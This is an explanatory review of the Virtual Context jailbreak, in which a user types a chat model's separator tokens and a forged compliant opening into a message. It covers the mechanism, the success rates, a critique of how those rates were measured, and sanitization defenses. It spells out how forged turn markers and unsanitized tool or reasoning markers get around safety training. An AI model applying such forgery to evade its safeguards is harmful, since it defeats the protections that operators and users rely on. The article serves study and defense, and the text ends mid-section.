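# Virtual Context: strengthening jailbreak attacks by inserting special tokens

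## How Virtual Context makes a model take a user's words for its own

Virtual Context is a technique for jailbreaking chat models, which means getting them to write things they were trained to refuse. *Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in June 2024, and the conference version appeared in the Findings of EMNLP that November. Inside an ordinary message, the user types the marker that a chat service normally puts between the user's words and the model's reply, then adds the first few words of a compliant answer. The model may treat those words as the start of its own reply and continue complying. Zhou and colleagues report that this raises the success rates of four existing jailbreaks by roughly 40 percentage points on average.

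### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that the model receives as one number. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of language models, chat models also work by continuing a sequence of tokens. They become chat models through further training on conversations in one fixed format, the chat template, which joins the messages together and marks who said what. The markers are often special tokens that developers add to the vocabulary for this purpose. Formats differ between models. For example, two chat models built on the same base model from the company Mistral use different markers, and each would do far worse with the other's.

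Suppose a user sends the message "Write a poem about rain". The service's software puts a start marker and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the message and a separator after it. The model's reply begins after the separator. A program called a tokenizer converts all of this text into one sequence of token numbers, and the model predicts the next token. In the model's chat training, an answer always followed the separator, so a poem is now the likely continuation. The model adds a token and runs again on the longer sequence, repeating this until it produces an end marker. Hugging Face warns that without the separator, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

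Now suppose the user types the request, then the separator, then "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The software treats all of it as the user's message, because all of it came from the message box. The model receives only the row of numbers. If the tokenizer gives the typed separator the same numbers as a genuine one, the row contains a complete request followed by the beginning of a reply, with nothing to show that the user typed both.

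Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, compare this flaw to SQL injection, a web attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy making the same comparison.

### The formulas

Zhou and colleagues use three markers: BOS for the beginning of the sequence, SEP for the separator and EOS for the end. If a user's input I consists of n ordinary tokens, the normal case is

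Tokenize(I) = BOS ∘ t₁…tₙ ∘ SEP

where ∘ means "followed by". (The formula omits the system prompt.) The reply is the run of l tokens that the model generates from there before it produces EOS:

Gen(BOS ∘ t₁…tₙ ∘ SEP) = tₙ₊₁…tₙ₊ₗ ∘ EOS

The attacker's input contains a SEP of its own, which splits it into a prefix and a suffix:

I = I_pre ∘ SEP ∘ I_suf

In the rain example the prefix is the request and the suffix is "Sure, here is a poem about rain". In a jailbreak the prefix is a harmful request x, optionally together with the text T of an existing jailbreak, or base attack. The suffix is an affirmative opening O, a first phrase that commits the reply to complying:

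I = x ⊕ T ∘ SEP ∘ O

The sign ⊕ means that the attacker either inserts the request into a ready-made text or adds a string to the end of the request. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues built O from the words "Sure, here is" and the request. In a separate test, they varied the length of O, starting from the single word "Sure".

### Why a few agreeable words matter so much

The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

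P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Safety training in the models of 2024 mostly lowered the probability of the first few tokens of a harmful reply, rather than of every token, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper tested two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 opened its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening alone had nearly the same effect as safety training. When the base versions, which had no safety training, were forced to begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

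The reverse also happens. When Qi and colleagues forced the safety-trained models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as they forced more tokens. They trace this to a gap in the training data. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, where a model gets scores for its own outputs, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

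Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why even training on complete refusals has little effect on the later tokens. Even before safety training, models tend to continue a reply the way it began. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the derivatives of its output probabilities with respect to its raw scores are small at that position (their squares sum to less than 2ε), so training on that word barely changes the model. Learning is therefore concentrated at the start of the reply. The proof needs probabilities near 1, but Lyu and colleagues consider values around 0.5 already high for open-ended text, so the theorem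 idealizes a real but weaker tendency.

An affirmative opening also seems to obscure the signs of harm in the model's internal activations. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a simple classifier used these activations to tell harmful requests from safe ones before the reply began, but its accuracy dropped to slightly above chance once the model had been given an affirmative opening.

### What the attacker needs

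Earlier attacks had to get the model to produce that opening itself. Gradient-based attacks search for a string that, when attached to the request, makes the model likely to begin with "Sure, here is". According to Zhou and colleagues, such a search takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes. Attacks that refine a prompt by trial and error take between one and a hundred forward passes. Virtual Context takes one, because the attacker writes the opening into the prompt. That figure covers only what Virtual Context adds, so combining it with a gradient-based attack still requires the search.

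Virtual Context is easy to combine with a base attack. The base attack's text goes before the typed separator and the opening goes after it, without adjusting either to fit the other.

The threat model gives the attacker roughly the same access as any user of a chat service. The attacker can send messages and read replies, but doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or sampling settings. The attacker does need to know the separator, which is easy to find for an open model because the tokenizer's configuration is public. Finding it for a closed model is much harder, and Zhou and colleagues did not solve that problem. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they used the special tokens of GPT-2, a 2019 model with no chat format, and could not confirm that these had any special meaning in the newer models.

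### The service adds a second separator

The formulas leave out a step. The service adds its separator to the end of every message, including one that already contains a separator. With the attacker's input in the place of the normal one, the row becomes

BOS ∘ I_pre ∘ SEP ∘ I_suf ∘ SEP

and the model starts writing after the second SEP. So it is not in the middle of "Sure, here is a poem about rain". It is at the beginning of what looks like yet another reply. This is not a quirk of one service. In the reference code for Llama 2, Meta appends the closing tag to whatever the user's message contains, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *ChatBug*, which appeared in the same month with a similar idea, avoids the problem: in the formula that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, give for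 their overflow attack, the attacker's words come last and no marker follows. The experiments with forced openings had the same advantage.

The second separator may even help the defender. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model tends to go back to refusing when a service inserts a genuine assistant marker into a reply that a jailbreak has already turned harmful. A service under attack by Virtual Context adds such a marker anyway. The marker's effect on Virtual Context is an inference, because the experiment tested replies in progress and not typed separators.

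The attack may still work, since a forged reply that starts out agreeing is part of the context, and context influences models. But it is harder to defend the explanation that the model treats the forged opening as its own text and continues it. One of Zhou and colleagues' measures is how often the reply begins with a phrase like "Sure, here is", and this count rises in nearly every combination they tried. If the model treated the typed opening as its own, it should continue from there without repeating it. It seems more likely that the model is imitating the forged reply.

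### Reserved identifiers and ordinary text

A typed separator has the most effect if the tokenizer converts it to the same token IDs as a genuine one. Whether this happens depends on how the model's developer defined the separators and how the service configured its tokenizer.

Many current models represent each marker with a reserved identifier, a number that ordinary text should never produce. Edelman and colleagues explain that if a user types a marker, the tokenizer should split it into ordinary tokens, so that only the template can produce the reserved identifier. But *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Alibaba's Qwen3, the twelve characters that open a turn can reach the model as either one reserved identifier or six ordinary tokens. Both versions look identical in every log. The server's tokenizer determines which one the model receives,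 and vLLM, a common program for running models, passes on the reserved identifier.

The difference matters because, in chat training, a reserved marker's number occurs only where a turn really begins or ends. Its vector, the list of values that the model looks up for each token, can therefore become a signal that a new turn has started. Zhan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with forged turns inside text from an outside tool. The forgery succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the reserved markers, 96.1% when they swapped in the vector of a different reserved marker, and only 58.4% when they used the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker out. In three pairs of models, the chat-trained version also favored the reserved marker more than the base version did.

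Other models mark the turns with ordinary text. According to Zhou and colleagues' list of templates, Vicuna, an open chat model, uses "user" and "assistant" in capitals, each followed by a colon. Someone pasting in an interview transcript could enter these markers by accident. Mistral's early models open each user message with the letters INST in square brackets and close it with the same tag plus a slash. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains that the first tokenizer encoded these tags as normal text, about three tokens each, and that nothing stopped users from typing them. Every later version gives the tags identifiers that no typed text can produce, but the software must also encode the tags correctly. *HF Tokenizer output does not match MistralTokenizer output*, a discussion on Hugging Face, shows Mistral's own tokenizer encoding the opening tag as the single identifier 3, while Hugging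 Face's encodes it as three ordinary tokens.

Llama 2 uses tags of the same form, which Meta lists under the heading "Special Tokens", but its tokenizer splits them into ordinary tokens. In hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, which decodes a Llama 2 prompt number by number, the start marker is the single identifier 1, but the opening tag is split into a bracket, the letters INST and another bracket. The closing tag, which is the separator, takes four ordinary tokens. Mintlify's *Tokenization*, a third-party guide to the code, supports this by showing a tokenizer that adds its own identifiers only for the start and end of a sequence.

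| Model | Genuine separator | What a typed separator becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | ordinary text | the same ordinary text |
| Llama 2 | four ordinary tokens | the same tokens, apart from differences in spacing |
| Mistral, first tokenizer | about three ordinary tokens | the same tokens |
| Mistral, later tokenizers | one reserved identifier | ordinary tokens, in Mistral's own software |
| Qwen3 | begins with a reserved identifier | depends on the server's tokenizer |

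Zhou and colleagues tested Vicuna, Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna and Llama 2 use ordinary text as separators. Mistral's guide does not specify which tokenizer Mixtral uses, and Zhou and colleagues had to guess the right marker for the GPT models. So although the paper's subtitle refers to "Special Token Injection", they do not establish for any of the five models that a typed separator reached the model as a reserved identifier.

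Which defenses can work depends on whether a model's markers are reserved identifiers or ordinary text. If they are reserved identifiers, a service can set its tokenizer to split typed markers into ordinary tokens, so that the model receives different token IDs for a forged marker than for a genuine one. If they are ordinary text, this setting doesn't help, because the genuine marker is already split into ordinary tokens. The service has to search messages for the marker and delete, alter or reject it, or else switch to a model with reserved markers. Meta's reference code for Llama 2 checks every message for the four tags and, if it finds one, returns an error instead of the model's answer. Any success against Llama 2 therefore depended on software without this check, or on a spelling of the separator that the check does not match.

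## The reported gains, and how to judge them

In the 2024 experiment, Virtual Context raised the average success rate of four existing jailbreaks from 33% to 71%. However, an attack counted as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The published sample prompt also combines the separator with a second trick. In a 2025 re-test on four newer models, with a stricter judge, the average gain over plain requests was 7 percentage points, most of it from one model.

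### The 2024 experiment

Zhou and colleagues took 104 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a collection of 520, and another 100 from a collection called MaliciousInstruct. They combined Virtual Context with four base attacks:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's gradients to search for a string to attach to the request.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the best candidates.
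- DeepInception is a fixed template that places the request inside nested fictional scenes.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request for up to 20 rounds, using the target's replies as feedback.

The table gives success rates in percent, without and with Virtual Context.

| Model | No base attack | GCG | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
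| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 74.0 | 20.2 → 85.6 | 58.7 → 76.9 | 89.8 → 67.3 | 46.9 → 61.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0 → 43.3 | 0 → 74.0 | 19.3 → 84.2 | 13.5 → 69.2 | 27.4 → 75.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.0 → 71.2 | 13.5 → 78.8 | 47.1 → 52.3 | 76.9 → 59.8 | 28.5 → 67.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.8 → 34.6 | 11.7 → 49.0 | 44.2 → 76.9 | 83.7 → 88.5 | 29.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.0 → 50.0 | 6.7 → 39.4 | 18.3 → 82.7 | 15.4 → 84.6 | 14.4 → 73.1 |
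| Reported average | 1.2 → 54.6 | 10.4 → 65.4 | 37.5 → 74.6 | 55.8 → 73.9 | 29.4 → 68.9 |

The average gains are 55.0 percentage points for GCG, 37.1 for AutoDAN, 18.0 for DeepInception and 39.5 for PAIR. Their mean is 37.4 points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 40%".

Of the 40 rates with a base attack, 28 correspond to a whole number of requests out of 104, so this comparison evidently used the AdvBench sample. The other 12 do not, and the paper doesn't explain why. For example, 84.23% of 104 would be 87.6 requests. Some runs may have used a different number of requests, or the table may contain errors.

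Virtual Context made two of the twenty combinations worse, lowering DeepInception's success rate by 22.5 points on GPT-3.5 and by 17.1 on Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DeepInception's long template draws the model's attention away from the separator, or that additions easily disturb a hand-written template. The first explanation could account for the success rate not rising, but not for it falling, and with the same template the rate rose by 69 points on Llama 2.

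Virtual Context also worked without a base attack, raising the reported average success rate from 1.15% to 54.6%. (The five models' rates for plain requests average 1.4%, not 1.15%.) Adding a base attack raised the average by only 16 more points, to 70.7%, with gains ranging from 11 points for GCG to 20 for AutoDAN. In six of the twenty combinations, adding the base attack lowered the success rate. On Vicuna, Virtual Context reached 71.2% alone but only 67.6% with PAIR, 59.8% with DeepInception and 52.3% with AutoDAN. It is therefore worth testing a model against Virtual Context with plain requests too.

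Zhou and colleagues used the MaliciousInstruct requests to test whether success depends on the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each token. In nearly every setting, Virtual Context alone succeeded at least 40% of the time on Llama 2 and 30% on Mixtral. These results are hard to interpret because the team gives no rates for plain requests under the same settings, and models don't reliably refuse everything in this collection. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that GPT-4 readily answers one of the requests, which asks for ideas for using marijuana edibles.

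The conference version adds a test of three general defenses, none of them designed to remove separators, on a model that Zhou and colleagues do not name. Virtual Context's success rate fell from 51.9% to 23.1% when the user's message was reworded, to 28.8% when the model was shown examples of refusals, and to 26.0% when it was reminded to behave responsibly. Virtual Context still did better than AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception, but its lead over PAIR under the reminder was only two requests out of 104. Each defense also eliminated a larger share of Virtual Context's successes than of PAIR's.

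### What counted as success

The success rate depends on a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An evasive or incoherent reply counts as a successful attack if it contains none of them. The list also includes "never" and "is not", which a fully compliant answer might well contain, so a successful attack can be counted as a failure.

Souly and colleagues measured how far such phrase matching departs from human judgment. Five people rated 1,361 replies to requests disguised with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the success of the attacks by 0.48 on average, more than any other method they tested. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). One reason is that jailbreaks can make answers worse. When they applied jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which didn't need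 them to answer, the ones best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of its answers.

The choice of measure matters for these base attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks, including the four used here, on three open models. The average success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching but 26.8% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. They did not validate that judge for this setting, but phrase matching clearly counted some failures as successes. One attack, which translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching and 2.7% according to the judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

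*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same month that shares two authors with *Virtual Context*, also found phrase matching unreliable. In its test on another jailbreak, phrase matching detected 34.8% of real successes and wrongly counted 21.9% of failures as successes. A language-model judge detected 65.2% and wrongly counted 8.2%, so the paper uses the judge for its main results.

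Zhou and colleagues' second measure, HarmScore, is a GPT-4 rating from 1 (harmless) to 5. They say it measures specific and useful advice, but GPT-4 is prompted to rate only how destructive or harmful a text is. It isn't shown the user's request or asked whether the text answers it, so a reply that merely repeats a harmful request could get a high score. Souly and colleagues found that a similar GPT-4 rating overstated success by 0.21, which is less than phrase matching did but still a lot.

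HarmScore did not always rise with the success rate. Adding Virtual Context to AutoDAN doubled the success rate but barely changed the average HarmScore, from 3.41 to 3.43. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's HarmScore fell from 4.16 to 2.11 while its success rate rose slightly. Virtual Context alone averaged 3.82, higher than in combination with any of the four base attacks.

In some cases the two measures are almost impossible to reconcile. With Virtual Context alone, Mixtral had a success rate of 34.6% and an average HarmScore of 4.44. That average includes failures, since GPT-3.5 has a HarmScore of 1.43 for plain requests, none of which succeeded. Even if every successful Mixtral reply scored 5, the failed ones must have averaged at least 4.1, although a refusal should score 1. Either the phrase list counted many harmful replies as failures or GPT-4 gave high scores to harmless ones.

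The third measure, Matching, is the share of replies with an affirmative opening. It rose by an average of 44 to 49 points, depending on the base attack. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their mechanism, although a repeated opening suggests imitation more than continuation. The list of accepted phrases is also broad, including "guide", "tutorial" and "You are". An affirmative opening does not guarantee success either. For GCG with Virtual Context on Llama 2, Matching was 76.0% and the success rate 39.4%, so at least 36% of the replies had an affirmative opening but still counted as refusals.

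Better measures than phrase matching now exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy for compliance and compares six other evaluators with human labels. Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT rubric matched the human labels for 89.5% of replies in one dataset and 93.0% in another. Nobody has published new scores for the 2024 replies using such a tool.

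### Low starting points

The size of a gain also depends on the base attack's success rate, and some of these rates were unusually low. Zhou and colleagues optimized the GCG strings on Llama 2 and reused them on the other models, where GCG alone succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time. They also reused AutoDAN prompts from the 7B version of Llama 2 on models whose internals they treated as inaccessible. Lu and colleagues excluded transferred attacks from their comparison, saying that transfer inevitably lowers the success rate.

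Nguyen and colleagues got much higher rates on Vicuna, also by phrase matching: 90% for GCG, 100% for AutoDAN and 96% for PAIR, compared with 13.5%, 47.1% and 28.5% in the 2024 experiment. Starting from 90%, GCG could not have gained the 65 points that Zhou and colleagues report. Nguyen and colleagues used a smaller version of Vicuna and only 50 requests, and they counted PAIR as successful if any of several replies passed. But the two results for DeepInception, whose fixed template needs no optimization, are nearly the same, at 78% and 76.9%. This suggests that weak prompts account for part of the difference, and that they left Virtual Context more room to improve GCG and AutoDAN than stronger prompts would have.

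The choice of requests and judge can affect the success rate as much as the quality of the prompts does. In the *Virtual Context* experiment, AutoDAN prompts made for Llama 2 succeeded on GPT-4 in 19.3% of cases. Lu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN prompts made for Llama 2 on GPT-4, using a different set of 96 requests and a language-model judge, and reported success in 51.0% of cases.

### Does the separator cause the gain?

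The average gain was largest on GPT-4, at 60.7 points, although Zhou and colleagues had to guess the separator for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On Vicuna, one of the other three models, the separator is public and the gain was 23.2 points. If the gain came from the model recognizing the separator, it should be smallest on the two GPT models.

GPT-4's replies also fit the proposed mechanism poorly. Matching was only 6.7% with GCG, 0% with AutoDAN and 1.9% with DeepInception, while the success rates were 74.0%, 84.2% and 69.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low Matching to the length of some prompts and to the uncertain tokens. Those reasons might explain why GPT-4 didn't react to the separator, but not why the success rates were high. GPT-4 could have continued silently from the forged opening, but only if it treated GPT-2's marker as the start of its own turn.

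More likely, something else in the prompt helped. The published sample prompt, written for Llama 2, disguises both the request and the markers, and tells the model to decode them before answering. Zhou and colleagues refer to this sample for their detailed settings, so the main results probably include the disguise. They acknowledge that the disguise improves the results and say their experiments show that Virtual Context is the core of the method, but they don't give the figures.

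The disguise makes the results harder to interpret in two ways. First, it could get a request past safety training even without a separator. In the disguised version, the model doesn't receive the separator as its usual tokens and has to reconstruct it from the text. Second, the disguise could distort all three measures. A model that only decoded the text would write out the harmful request followed by "Sure, here is". That reply would contain no refusal phrase and would include the opening that Matching checks for, and GPT-4 might rate it as harmful. It is unknown how often this happened, but the risk is real because some replies only translated a request back into English.

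Zhou and colleagues tested affirmative openings of length 5, 10, 20 and 30, apparently measured in characters, since "Sure," counts as length 5. Length 10 worked best, with HarmScores of 4.59 on Mixtral and 4.17 on Llama 2, compared with 3.85 and 3.49 for length 5. Longer openings did worse than length 10, though Mixtral's score rose from 3.26 at length 20 to 4.01 at length 30. This shows that the wording matters, but every version included both a separator and an opening.

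Isolating the separator's effect would require comparing the full prompt with an otherwise identical one that has no separator, both with and without the disguise. It would also require testing a version with the separator but no opening. Zhou and colleagues report none of these comparisons. Zhan and colleagues did isolate the marker's effect, but in a different attack.

The disguise also casts doubt on the claim that Virtual Context prompts could evade filters that look for strange text. Zhou and colleagues base this claim on the low perplexity they report for the prompts, meaning that a language model assigns the text high probability. They attribute the low perplexity to the prompts being natural language apart from the special tokens. The disguised sample doesn't fit that description, and they did not test such a filter.

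### The re-test on newer models

In *MetaBreak* (October 2025), Zhu, Xiang and colleagues tested Virtual Context on four open models: Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-4. They ran the models on their own server, with software that wraps the user's message in the usual chat template. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 requests across 44 topics. Its judge, a language model trained for the task, counts a reply as successful only if it contains material that directly helps with the request. The last column of the table comes from a manual check of 44 questions.

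| Model | Plain request | Virtual Context | Replies continuing the forged opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 31.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.2% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.7% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Average | 28.0% | 34.7% | – |

Virtual Context did slightly worse than the plain request on two models but gained 9 points on Gemma 2 and 21 on Phi-4. Without Phi-4, the average gain would be 2 points. The judge also probably overcounted the attack's successes somewhat. Zhu and colleagues checked 25 of the replies it had counted as successes and found that 24% were not. If that share held for all of them, the true average success rate would be about 26%. But 25 replies are a small sample, and Zhu and colleagues report no such check for the plain requests.

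In the check of 44 questions, Zhu and colleagues used the disguised form of the prompt and recorded whether each model decoded it and then continued from the forged opening. Qwen 2.5 refused or failed to decode it in 90.9% of cases, and Gemma 2 in 81.8%. Llama 3.3 decoded it 88.6% of the time but never continued from the opening, which it seemed to treat as part of the question. Only Phi-4 often continued from the opening, as the proposed mechanism predicts. (Its figures add up to 102%, so one reply appears to have been counted twice.) Gemma 2 never did, so its gain must have another cause.

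For Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the test therefore measures the disguise more than the separator, because most attacks ended before the model had a forged turn to respond to. An undisguised separator might do better or worse on these models, depending on how the server's tokenizer handles it.

The gain without a base attack fell from about 53 points in 2024 to 7 points in 2025, and the drop may have several causes. The models, the requests and the judge all changed. SORRY-Bench includes requests that many models answer anyway, such as one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment. Plain requests therefore already succeeded 28% of the time, compared with about 1% in 2024, and a confusing prompt could spoil answers that the model would otherwise have given. Zhu and colleagues also ran Virtual Context only as a comparison for their own method, so they had little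 incentive to adapt it to each model. Still, the re-test shows that the 2024 rates don't automatically carry over to newer models.

Zhu and colleagues also passed the prompts through three input filters, separate models that can block a message before it reaches the chat model. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 84.5% of the Virtual Context prompts and 77.3% of the plain requests. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99.9% and 99.8%, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 64.0% and 50.0%. Since the filters also flagged so many plain requests, they were probably reacting mainly to the harmful request and not to the separator. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the filters flagged harmless messages, which a service would need to know before using one to block users.

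## Removing special tokens from user input

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether removing the separator from a user's message stops Virtual Context. They recommended adding the attack to red-teaming, in which developers attack their own model to find weaknesses.

Other researchers supply the evidence on token sanitization, which means deleting, altering or re-encoding special tokens in untrusted text before the model reads it. Sanitization can guarantee that no typed text becomes a reserved identifier, but the model may still obey text that looks like a marker. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) found that reserved identifiers added only 7.1 percentage points to the success rate of a forged turn, which is text in one message that imitates the start of another speaker's message. Zhan and colleagues found gaps of 39 to 66 points on three of four model families. The results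 differ largely because of the test conditions.

### Keeping markers apart from text

The usual remedy for SQL injection is to send the database its command and the visitor's text separately. In the 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy argues for the same separation in language models. He says a tokenizer should never turn text into special tokens, and the service's own code should add them. He guessed that about half of existing code had bugs related to this.

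A year earlier, *Little Bobby endoftext* (Carlini, 2023) had described a similar bug in GPT-4 as a new form of command injection. GPT-4 ignored an end-of-document marker when a user typed it. But when Carlini got GPT-4 to write the marker, the model stopped answering a question about a tokenizer and began writing about obesity. Filtering user input doesn't remove markers that the model generates.

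The split_special_tokens option in Hugging Face's library makes the tokenizer encode special tokens as ordinary text. Willison shows that the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3, normally a single special token, becomes six ordinary tokens when the option is on. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the option is off by default. A service that turns it on has to encode the user's message separately from the template, or the option will split the template's own markers too.

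Typed markers can also cause problems unrelated to jailbreaks. *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes a bug that affected vLLM from version 0.6.1 until it was fixed in version 0.20.0. Anyone could disrupt a server by sending a text-only message that spelled out the placeholders for images or videos.

### What to do with a typed marker

Suppose a student asks "What does SEP do in a chat template?", with the model's actual separator in place of SEP. By default, the tokenizer may put a turn boundary in the middle of the question. The table shows five ways to prevent this.

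| Treatment | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delete the marker | What does do in a chat template? |
| Mask it with a placeholder | What does [removed] do in a chat template? |
| Replace its characters with look-alikes | What does ＳＥＰ do in a chat template? |
| Re-encode it as ordinary text | The original question, with SEP as several ordinary tokens |
| Use an encoder that cannot produce reserved identifiers | The same, for every marker the model has |

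Deleting the marker makes the student's question unanswerable. Masking it shows that something is missing, but not what. Look-alike characters keep the marker readable for a person, but the model receives different characters and may repeat them in its answer. Re-encoding changes only the token IDs and leaves the text intact.

A service can also reject the message. By default, the encoding function in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error if the text contains a special token, according to a copy of the code hosted by GeneNetwork. Legitimate users can run into such checks. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant, krzysztop asked how to get around one because the files of a project for learning about language models contained special tokens. Someone replied that the check exists to prevent prompt injection, an attack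 that places instructions in text the model should treat as data.

Yang and colleagues built an encoder of the last kind in the table. If C is the set of reserved identifiers that the template uses, and E(t) is the set of identifiers that the encoder produces from a text t, the requirement is

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

Encoding text must never produce a reserved identifier, whatever the text is. An ordinary tokenizer breaks this rule when the text is a marker, because it looks for markers in a table before it splits the rest into tokens. Yang and colleagues copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table. To build a prompt, they run the chat template with placeholders where the messages belong. They then replace the template's markers with reserved identifiers directly and encode everything else with the copy. Mistral's own software follows the same principle by joining reserved identifiers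 to the encoded messages in code.

This method doesn't need a list of forbidden spellings. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 versions of the markers with altered capitals, spacing and Unicode characters. Without a defense, 27.3% of them produced a reserved identifier, compared with 5.1% with Hugging Face's option on and none with the new encoder. Filters that search for the markers' text also blocked all of them, but only the encoder's result follows from its design.

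An empty table isn't enough for every model. Zhan and colleagues point out that in Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, the identifiers of five tool markers belong to the basic vocabulary, so the normal splitting step could still produce them. Their own encoder searches all the ways to divide the text into tokens, excludes those that use a reserved identifier, and picks the one with the fewest tokens. At least one division always remains because the vocabulary has a token for every possible byte.

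### The markers that the option misses

To find out how many models are exposed, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They kept the 256 that had a chat template, at least one special token, and a tokenizer that loaded without running code supplied with the model. They put each special token in user messages alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and in other Unicode forms, then checked whether the tokenized messages contained special token IDs.

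All 256 tokenizers were forgeable by default. Through Hugging Face's function for applying the chat template, which Willison had hoped would handle typed markers correctly, 99.6% were forgeable. With split_special_tokens on, 56.6% were still forgeable.

The option splits only the tokens that a model's developer has declared special, and developers often leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, includes a list of Qwen's tokens in which the image and video placeholders are marked as special but the tool and reasoning markers are not. The option therefore leaves the tool and reasoning markers whole, without any warning. In the audit, 84.7% of Qwen's 59 tokenizers and 72.2% of DeepSeek's 18 stayed forgeable with the option on, compared with none of Meta's 8, Google's 5 or OpenAI's 3.

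Zhan and colleagues found much the same in a separate count. In 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which account for 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models, the option left tool or reasoning markers that an attacker could forge. This is a problem for agents, models that use tools, because outside text reaches them between those markers.

### The cost to legitimate text

Yang and colleagues also measured how well models handle text that contains markers. They put a short log with two of the model's own markers into a user message and asked the model to copy the log, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace them with the word "redacted". The table gives the average accuracy of five models over 200 such tasks.

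| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Look-alikes | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' encoder | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Without any treatment, the models did badly partly because copying a marker can require them to output the token that ends their own turn. The new encoder helped most when the exact text of the marker mattered. Masking worked better for redaction because it had already done part of the task.

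These are artificial tasks, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how often real messages contain markers. Markers will appear in the documentation, logs and tokenizer files given to a coding assistant, but they are probably rare in the input to most other services. Text without markers is unaffected. On 296 ordinary tasks, every treatment left every token unchanged. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that their encoder changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. Deletion may therefore do very little harm in a service whose users have no reason to type markers.

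### The effect on attacks

To test the attacks, Yang and colleagues gave five models a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text or answering a question about a passage. At the end of the text, they added an instruction to ignore the task and output a fixed string. An attack succeeded if the string appeared in the reply.

The attacks used the same instruction but put different markers in front of it. The forged user turn closed the user's message, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user message. Of the other two attacks, one forged a system message and the other forged a tool result. Only two of the models had a template with tool results, so the last row averages those two.

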